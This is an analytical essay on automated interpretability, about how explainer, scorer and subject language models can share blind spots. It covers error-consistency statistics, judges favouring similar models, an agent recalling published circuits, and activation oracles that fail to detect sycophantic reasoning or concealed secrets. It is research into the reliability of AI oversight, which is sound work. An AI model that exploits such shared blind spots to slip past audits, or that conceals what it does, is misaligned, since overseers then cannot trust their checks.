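# Correlated blind spots between explainer models and the models they explain

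## How language models explain other networks, and where shared errors can enter

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe what happens inside a neural network, often another language model. Researchers turned to it because these networks have far more parts than people can inspect by hand. The network under study is called the subject model, or "target model" in many papers. In a typical set-up, a model called the explainer is given data from inside the subject model and writes a short English description of some part of it. Whatever grades the description is called the scorer, and it is typically another model or another copy of the explainer.

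The explainer and the subject model have usually been trained on much of the same web text. They often share an architecture, and sometimes one is a copy of the other. If both make the same mistake, the explainer may miss signs of it inside the subject, and a scorer that makes the same mistake may accept the explainer's description anyway. Researchers have only begun to measure how often this happens and whether explainers from other developers or other kinds of checks would catch these mistakes.

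### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. In the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, these vectors are 512 or 1,024 numbers long.

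Individual neurons, the units of a layer, are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A feature, in this sense, is a direction that responds to a recognisable kind of input, such as legal terms or words that begin with "w".

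A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation x, turns it into a long list of coefficients c, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used,

c = ReLU(Mx + b) and x̂ = Mᵀc,

where each row of the matrix M is one feature, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

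‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), SAEs typically learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Training does not assign meanings to these features. Each one is a row of numbers, so a person or a model has to look at the texts that activate it and work out what they have in common.

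### The explain-and-score procedure

The procedure that most later work builds on comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who set out to improve the prompts in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps as follows:

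1. Run a large body of text through the subject and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long, from the subject's own training data.
2. Take the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. Show them to the explainer, with each token's activation value beside it, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
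3. Give the description to a simulator, along with text the explainer has not seen. The simulator predicts, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron will fire on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with what the neuron really did.

GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. The simulator together with the comparison in the last step makes up the scorer. The score is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated activations s, over all tokens of the test text:

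r = cov(a, s) / (sd(a) · sd(s)).

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations have a perfect positive linear relation to the real ones, and 0 means no linear relation. Chen (2026) shows in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the score r unchanged, so a simulator that gets the pattern right can score well even if its scale is wrong.

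The choice of test text affects the score considerably. A neuron or feature may fire so rarely that a small random sample contains no example of it firing, so researchers usually mix passages on which it fires strongly with random ones and call the resulting score top-and-random. Cunningham and colleagues used five fragments of each kind, 640 tokens in all. Among their first five features, GPT-4's label about words with the letter "W" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than a label with no predictive value.

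Scores were mostly low in the original work too. OpenAI's summary page for the project reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It also notes that these explanations describe correlations between a neuron and the input text, and may fail badly on other kinds of text. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which overwrites the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, explain that this test was expensive to run and that the team mostly relied on correlation as a stand-in. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a later audit of the GPT-4 explanations, found high error rates and little to no causal efficacy even among the most confident ones.

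Most pipelines now explain SAE features and replace simulation with yes-or-no tests that need less compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes two of these tests. In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. Other researchers train an explainer to take the activation itself as input instead of text excerpts, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders also take activations as input.

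### What makes a blind spot correlated

A blind spot is a kind of fact about the subject that an explainer reliably misses or misdescribes. Every explainer presumably has some. The blind spot is correlated when the explainer is more likely to miss a fault, given that the subject has that fault, than its average miss rate suggests:

P(explainer misses the fault | subject has the fault) > P(explainer misses the fault).

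Interpreting the right-hand side requires knowing whether the explainer would miss faults that this subject does not have. One could test this by making evidence by hand for each fault on a long list and checking whether the explainer spots it. Bills and colleagues did something similar with "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known right answer, and Lee and colleagues later tested their prompts on 19 of them.

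Suppose the list has 100 faults, of which the explainer misses 20 and the subject has 30. If the explainer's misses were unrelated to the subject's faults, it would miss about 6 of those 30. But if it misses 15 of the 30 and only 5 of the other 70, its average miss rate is still 20%, and an auditor who relies on that average will expect about 6 missed faults when there are 15.

A weaker explainer that misses half of everything would also miss 15 of the subject's 30 faults, but its misses would not be correlated with those faults. The two explainers need different remedies. The weak one does badly on any test, so its users know not to trust it, and a more capable model should help. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer, although GPT-4 still gave worse explanations than humans did. Replacing the correlated explainer with a bigger model from the same developer,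 trained on the same text, might fix the 5 scattered misses but leave the other 15. Users also have little reason to look for those 15 because the correlated explainer's average score is respectable.

The inequality can also run the other way, since closeness to the subject may help an explainer interpret it. Li and colleagues found that a model usually learns to explain its own features better than a different model does. The definition doesn't involve intent in either direction, so it doesn't describe a model that recognises a fault and deliberately misdescribes it.

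### Three pairs that can share errors

If the subject and the explainer share an error, the problem starts when the explainer writes the label, because it has the evidence but doesn't flag it as odd. The label may be wrong, or it may be true but omit the one thing an auditor would want to know. Later steps in the pipeline can't recover the missing information unless something other than the explainer examines the subject again.

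The explainer and the scorer can also share an error, even when the subject does not. Suppose an explainer confuses alligators with crocodiles and labels an alligator feature "crocodiles". If the scorer confuses them too, it will predict activity on text about alligators, the predictions will match the real activations, and the wrong label will earn a high score. Because the score compares predictions with the subject's real activations, a wrong label can score well only if the scorer misreads it in a way that matches the explainer's mistake. A human reader who takes the label literally will wrongly think the feature responds to crocodiles.

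Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, say one reason to use different models as explainer and simulator is that an explainer could use a misunderstood concept, or even a code that no human can read, and still score well with a simulator that shares the misunderstanding. Their own experiments, on image classifiers, used two different models from the SigLIP family, which may only partly guard against this problem. Many pipelines use one model for both roles. In *Group-SAE* (2024), a project on more efficient SAE training, gemini-2.0-flash did both. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs, has one judge draft the description and then predict which held-out sequences activate the feature, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain and GPT-3.5 to simulate, but only because OpenAI's public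 interface didn't supply the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. Kim and colleagues call the whole arrangement a "self-referential" loop. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues considered the possibility of unreadable codes and checked that people preferred the explanations that scored well. This check is reassuring about codes, but less so about errors that the human checkers also make.

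Finally, shared errors can enter when researchers use one explainer to check another. DECODE, which Kim and colleagues built to diagnose bad labels, treats three explainers like independent coders in qualitative research and takes their agreement as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may reflect shared biases, and they add three scoring methods as a second opinion. But those methods also use language models, so their value as a check depends on how independent the scorers are. Lee and colleagues relied on agreement more directly. They graded GPT-3.5's descriptions of 3,880 neurons by their similarity to GPT-4's, mostly using neurons where GPT-4's description had a high simulation score. If the two OpenAI models shared a misconception, it would raise GPT-3.5's grade. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares explainers more cleanly. Gemini Flash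 and GPT-4o-mini described the same features, and a single scorer, different from both, graded all of the descriptions.

Explainers can also share mistakes because they see the same evidence, even if they don't share training. Two explainers given the same five excerpts may agree because the excerpts are unrepresentative, and an explainer from an unrelated developer would make the same mistake. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples are concise and specific but lose accuracy on passages where the feature fires more weakly. Oikarinen and Weng found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted, on average, for 0.258% of its total effect on the network's output. Correcting errors of this kind requires changing the evidence, since a different explainer would see the same examples.

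A high score for a bad label also does not prove that explainer and scorer share a misconception. Chen tested a rule on stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The rule ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the centre token of the passage is highlighted. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating passages) of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. The exact gap is uncertain, because Chen had to reconstruct the highlighting from the pipeline's code, and the rule drops to 0.880 when highlights are placed randomly in the non-activating passages. But items that a rule can solve without the label are weak evidence about the label. Low scores are ambiguous too. Kim and colleagues distinguish failures of the explainer from failures of the SAE, which may produce features that no explainer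 could label well, either because they fire on a jumble or because the SAE has split one concept between two features along an arbitrary line.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A subject model has picked up some false beliefs that are common in web text, in the sense that its outputs treat them as true: the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, people use only a tenth of their brains, goldfish forget everything after three seconds. One of its features fires on statements of this sort and on little else. (A current model probably knows that these particular claims are myths. They are here so that the reader can see the error; the cases worth worrying about involve beliefs that are less famous for being wrong.)

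The explainer learned from the same web pages, so it classifies the myths in the five top excerpts as true and labels the feature "facts". The scorer then receives this label and ten new passages. Five contain more of the same myths, and five are random, such as a recipe, computer code, or a hotel review. For simplicity, suppose it scores whole passages and the true activation is 10 on each myth and 0 elsewhere. The scorer also classifies the myths as true, so it predicts 10 for them and 0 for the rest. The correlation is exactly 1, the highest possible score. A second explainer, used as a check, labels the feature "general knowledge". An auditor who searches the labels for signs of false beliefs would miss this feature.

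Suppose instead that the explainer had written the correct label, "popular misconceptions". The scorer, which classifies the myths as true, would predict 0 for them, and the label would get no credit. A pipeline that writes several candidate labels and keeps the one with the best score would therefore discard it and keep "facts".

A scorer without the false beliefs would catch the mistake, since it would not count the myths as facts. The existing scorer can also reveal the mistake if the test includes five more passages, all of true facts, which do not activate the feature. The scorer predicts 10 for these as well, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. This works even if nobody knows that the myths are false, because it only requires testing the label on passages that fit it but do not activate the feature. A random sample of web text will contain few such passages. EleutherAI, the research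 group behind the detection and fuzzing pipeline, similarly complains that simulation scoring favours recall, so a very broad explanation, as "facts" is here, can still earn a high correlation.

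## Measuring whether two models fail on the same cases

How often two models agree mostly reflects how accurate they are. Two models that are each right 95% of the time and make errors independently will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of questions. Two models that are each right only 60% of the time and share three quarters of their errors will match on just 80%. Raw agreement therefore makes the pair that shares most of its errors look more independent.

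### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this problem when they compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, into a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for accuracies a₁ and a₂. A k of 0 means the errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, a k of 1 means the two models fail on exactly the same cases, and a negative k means they tend to fail on different ones.

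Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right, and share 7 of every 10 errors:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 87 | 3 |
| **A wrong** | 3 | 7 |

Observed agreement is 0.87 + 0.07 = 0.94. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so k = 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets k as a probability of copying. If B copied A's result two thirds of the time and otherwise answered independently with the same accuracy, k would be about 0.67.

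k is undefined when both models are perfect, and unreliable when they are nearly perfect, because it then depends on a handful of errors. In the table above, if the models had shared 6 errors instead of 7, k would have dropped to 0.56. The maximum possible k also depends on how close the two models' accuracies are. In the previous section's example, the explainer missed 20 of 100 faults, the subject missed 30, and both missed the same 15, which gives a k of 0.47. Even if all 20 of the explainer's misses had been among the subject's 30, k would have reached only 0.74. A middling k between a strong model and a weak one can therefore mean that the weak model also makes almost all of the strong model's errors.

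Geirhos and colleagues add that similar errors don't prove similar inner workings. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same list. This matters if an auditor wants to predict whether two explainers' errors will keep overlapping on cases outside a given test, but not if the auditor only wants to measure the overlap on that test.

### How often both models miss

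For an auditor, the useful quantity is usually the share of faults that get past both models. If the models miss faults at rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (counting each miss as 1 and each catch as 0), then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The left-hand term is the joint miss rate if the two models were independent, and the right-hand term is the extra that comes from shared errors. For the pair in the table, m₁ = m₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.67, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.67 × 0.09, or about 7%, compared with 1% under independence. If the second model were used to check the first, it would catch about 30% of the first model's misses, rather than the 90% expected under independence.

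Here ρ and k are equal because the two miss rates are equal. Both rescale the same covariance between the two sets of errors, so they differ only a little when the miss rates differ (0.49 against 0.47 in the previous section's example). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, gives the algebra for k.

The formula covers only pairs. With three or more models, even a complete list of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often they all miss the same fault, as Josef Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* by specialising a classical result. For example, suppose models A and B each miss half of all faults, independently, and model C misses a fault exactly when A and B both miss it or both catch it. Every pair is uncorrelated, yet all three miss the same quarter of the faults, where three independent models with the same miss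 rates would all miss an eighth. If C instead misses a fault exactly when only one of A and B does, every pair is still uncorrelated, but no fault gets past all three.

Josef Chen found that predictions from pairwise correlations can underestimate how often every model fails. He ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model that he fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4 times the prediction. He also found more shared failures than predicted on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

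### CAPA

Error consistency treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Whether the wrong answers match matters for explanations, because comparing two explainers' labels for a feature can reveal a mistake only if the labels differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that separates these cases, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as k, but with new definitions of observed and expected agreement for multiple-choice questions:

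κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options o

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average over questions of 1/(n − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and n is the number of options. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that are as accurate as the real ones and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.

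If the earlier pair answers questions with ten options and each model puts all its probability on one answer, κₚ is 0.68 when the models choose the same wrong option on all 7 shared errors and 0.31 when they choose different wrong options every time. Error consistency is 0.67 in both cases. Using probabilities also avoids exaggerating some small differences between models. A model that splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options is almost identical to one that splits it 49 to 51, although their top answers differ. On two-option questions without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

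CAPA's weak point is its assumption that independent models would spread their errors evenly across the wrong options. Real exam questions often contain one tempting wrong option, and CAPA will score two models as similar even if they chose it independently. Its score, κₚ, also counts agreement on right answers, so it doesn't separate whether two models fail on the same questions from whether they give the same wrong answers.

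### Results from models of 2024 and earlier

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a model grades similar models more generously. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and asked 39 models each question twice, once with the answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate how similar each model was to each of nine language models serving as judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

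Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks across the judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Some correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge is expected even without bias, because a good model deserves high scores and also resembles a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. It was generally weaker for the larger ones. I expect every judge to favor similar models to some degree, which is also a concern when models score explanations. However, the result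 is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

They also tested how similarity affects what one model learns from another, by training larger models on answers from smaller ones that had been specialised for a task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the student gained more when it and its teacher made different errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. The students started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 points. They would have gained 14.1 points if they had made perfect use of the student's and teacher's combined knowledge.

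Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which is the result most relevant to the future of automated interpretability. They took 130 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and measured how similar each one was to other developers' models in its group. The trend appeared on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and question difficulty explained little of it. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

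Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, came to a similar conclusion with a simpler measure. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, they checked whether the models had picked the same wrong option. They did this for 349 models on 12,032 questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They then used a regression to estimate how features of a pair change its agreement:

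| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement from random guessing | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Effect of same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Effect of same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 |

The chance levels differ because most Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. Every pair on Hugging Face was above chance, as were 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

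On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared company did. On Hugging Face, architecture had the larger effect, but "architecture" there is a software label such as "Qwen2ForCausalLM", and many of the 349 models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. Part of the effect therefore probably comes from shared lineage. Company names are also an imperfect guide. Text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

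These percentages can't go into the joint miss formula because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both have failed. A pair that rarely fails together could still score 100%. Kim, Garg and colleagues got closer to measuring joint failure in two further experiments. When they used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

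They also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were correlated here too, although the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from zero. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When every firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been independent. Some of the applicants left out were presumably a bad fit for the job.

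Some of the trend with accuracy may not reflect a real convergence of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues note that their measure and CAPA both treat all wrong options alike, while some are closer to correct and may attract better models in particular. Wrong answer keys would have the same effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors of more accurate models. I doubt that this explains the whole trend, but it could explain some of it.

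### Measurements on 2026 models

Models released since then still share many errors. Josef Chen measured 15 models from 9 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families (0.53 against 0.46 on the mixture, 0.40 against 0.38 on MMLU-Pro). If two explainers each missed 10% of faults and their errors had a correlation of 0.38, about 4.4% of faults would be missed by both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

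The most direct evidence on whether more capable models share more errors comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which language models judged which of two responses was better. On RewardBench, a standard test for judges, the leading commercial models were more accurate than open-weight models (whose weights are public) but shared more of their errors. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was 0.07. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the leading models were only slightly more accurate. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges still shared more errors than the open-weight judges did, but the Gemini judges differed little from the open-weight ones. The experiment does not identify the cause.

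The joint miss rate depends on the checker's own miss rate as well as the correlation, so the 0.07 correlation alone doesn't show that open-weight models are good checkers. If the main model misses 10% of faults, a checker that misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves 5.0% undetected by either model. A checker that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.42, leaves 4.8%.

Other 2026 measurements are harder to compare:

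- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong options by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each one was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those whose writing differed most. They judged likeness by how well a compression program could shorten the two models' texts together.
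- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, with no correction for tempting options. A majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These are older models, and the figure is probably inflated. All forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, however independently they reason.

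Some apparent overlap also comes from how the tests work. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Removing this effect left only marginal structure.

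Models clearly still share errors, and the RewardBench result fits a continued link between shared errors and capability. But it is still unclear whether errors have kept converging as models improved, because none of these studies repeats the test that Goel and colleagues ran, which sorted many models by accuracy and compared them across developers. Tieman and Markou deliberately hold accuracy fixed, and Josef Chen mainly compares benchmarks and families.

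### From exam questions to explanations

None of these experiments involved a model explaining a network, but their results make it a bad default to assume that two models' errors are independent. An auditor who picks two capable models from different developers should expect them to share a substantial part of their errors on questions of fact and reasoning, and should want evidence before assuming that explanations are any different.

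The size of the overlap on exams may not carry over to labeling features. An explainer that wrongly states that goldfish forget everything after three seconds can still correctly label a feature "claims about goldfish memory". The error matters only when the correct label depends on whether the claims are true. On the other hand, explainers might share habits that no exam would reveal, such as describing the topic of a passage when the feature responds to its tone.

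Question format also affects how often models fail together. Josef Chen asked about 52 models the same graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, all the models got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Guessing probably helps when there are options, since with enough models at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Explainers write free text, so multiple-choice results may understate how often a whole group of them fails together.

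A correlation computed over all features can also hide the overlap that an auditor cares about most. Suppose 40 of 1,000 features concern deception, and two explainers each mislabel 100 features, including all 40 deception features. If their other 60 errors are independent, they will share about 44 errors, which gives a correlation of 0.375, almost exactly what Josef Chen measured on MMLU-Pro. If the shared errors were instead spread evenly over all the features, the correlation would be the same, but the two explainers would both mislabel about 2 of the 40 deception features.

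The formulas would work just as well for explanations, given a set of features whose correct labels are known in advance. The neuron puzzles from OpenAI's original project are the right kind of test, but Lee and colleagues had only 19 of them. An explainer that fails a fifth of the puzzles fails about four, too few to tell a k of 0.2 from a k of 0.5 with any confidence.

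## Errors that come from shared training data

An explainer can give a correct answer about a subject model without using any evidence from inside it. It may have seen a paper on that model during training. It may reconstruct the text the subject was processing and paraphrase it, or guess from general knowledge of how language models behave. These answers are often right because both models learned from much the same text, and the subject usually behaves as that text suggests. A test that only counts correct answers therefore credits the explainer with reading the network even when it hasn't. If the subject then behaves unexpectedly, the explainer may give the same plausible answer and be wrong.

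### Recalling a published answer

A circuit is a group of components in a network that perform one task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to describe what each component of a circuit does. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses and ran experiments on the model, such as replacing the component's output with its output on a different prompt. It made about 14 tool calls per component. They tested the agent on six circuits that human researchers had already described, in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. GPT-5 then judged which published descriptions each of the agent's matched.

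The agent seemed competitive with the human experts. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude, without experiments or web access, what it knew about one of the circuits. GPT-2 Small uses this circuit to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude cited the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues that described the circuit. It also listed the circuit's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by layer and number, with the role of each. GPT-5 recalled much of the circuit too, although its list of heads only partly matched Claude's.

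The agent's ordinary output gave little sign of this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary, and it still got some components wrong. An auditor who looked for copied phrases or suspiciously perfect scores would probably have missed the problem. The overlap is between Claude's training data and the literature about GPT-2 Small, which came out in 2019 and was not trained on the paper. The risk is therefore highest for the models that researchers have studied most, which are also the models they tend to validate new tools on.

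Claude could also do well without recalling anything specific. Another circuit tracks which object is in which box. Claude said every time that it didn't recognise this circuit, yet it often sketched an algorithm broadly like the published one. In the published account, 40 of the circuit's 64 heads fetch the right object, so an agent that gave all 64 heads this description without running any experiments would match the paper on 62.5% of them.

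To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence on the Mary-and-John circuit. They replaced each experimental result with the mixture

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

An agent working purely from memory would be equally accurate at any noise level α. Accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7, and Haklay and colleagues concluded that the agent relied more on evidence than on memory. I think that is a fair reading. However, at high α the evidence clearly conflicts with the published answer, whereas auditors more often have evidence that is merely thin, and an agent may rely more on memory in those cases.

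The agent also disagreed with some published findings that look doubtful. A published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one head as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

Another proposed score needs no published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the subject's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. But an agent could still do very well by reciting the published grouping from memory. On the Mary-and-John circuit, that grouping scored 0.21, while the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28.

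### Answering without the activations

Activation oracles are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into their input. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, they are trained partly to predict the text that came before or after an activation. This teaches an oracle to recover nearby words, which are enough to answer many questions about a model's state.

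Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on safety-relevant tasks. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many of the apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle paraphrases decoded text instead of reporting anything deeper. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes answer from its own weights and ignore the activations.

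Three of the tasks were designed so that text inversion couldn't help:

- The subject was given an arithmetic problem, and the oracle had to predict the answer from activations taken before any of the answer appeared. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- The subject changed its answer to suit the user's preference and wrote a justification that never mentioned the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from ordinary reasoning.
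- The subject was given a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. The oracle could not identify what the subject was confused about.

The oracles were at or near chance on all three. They did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but a follow-up experiment with edited text suggested that their correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activation.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3 models frequently produce falsehoods about censored topics such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. An auditor would want to know whether the subject model's activations nevertheless contain the truth. But when Jakkli and colleagues applied oracles to censored topics in Chinese models, the oracles' answers came mostly from their own pretraining knowledge. An oracle's true answer about Tiananmen is therefore not evidence that the subject model represents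 the truth, even if it does.

A no-activation ablation is recommended as a standard check. The oracle gets the same question without the activations, to see whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer may still be true of the subject model, but the activations contributed nothing to it. Vague answers make such checks harder to interpret, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the released Qwen3 oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

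*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) disputes part of this. Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations, which pulls accuracy towards 50% even when the oracle gives "Yes" a higher probability in cases where "Yes" is correct. On a test for sycophantic reasoning, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) An oracle that ignored its activations would give every case the same score and have an AUC of 0.5, so this one was using them, though it might have been using them to recover text.

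Bauer and colleagues also changed the oracle's training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a subject model's reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

They also suggest sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree. On a task where the subject had been trained to conceal a secret word, accuracy was 46.6% without this filter and 94.3% on the answers it kept, which covered only 19.4% of cases. The filter should work well against random errors, but I expect it to do much less about answers that come from the oracle's own training, because the oracle would probably give the same answer each time.

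### What the transcript already reveals

Explainers can also draw on their general knowledge when reading the subject's visible output, so any test of an interpretability tool needs to measure how well the same explainer does without the tool. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Would this change your answer?* on behaviours that nobody had planted.

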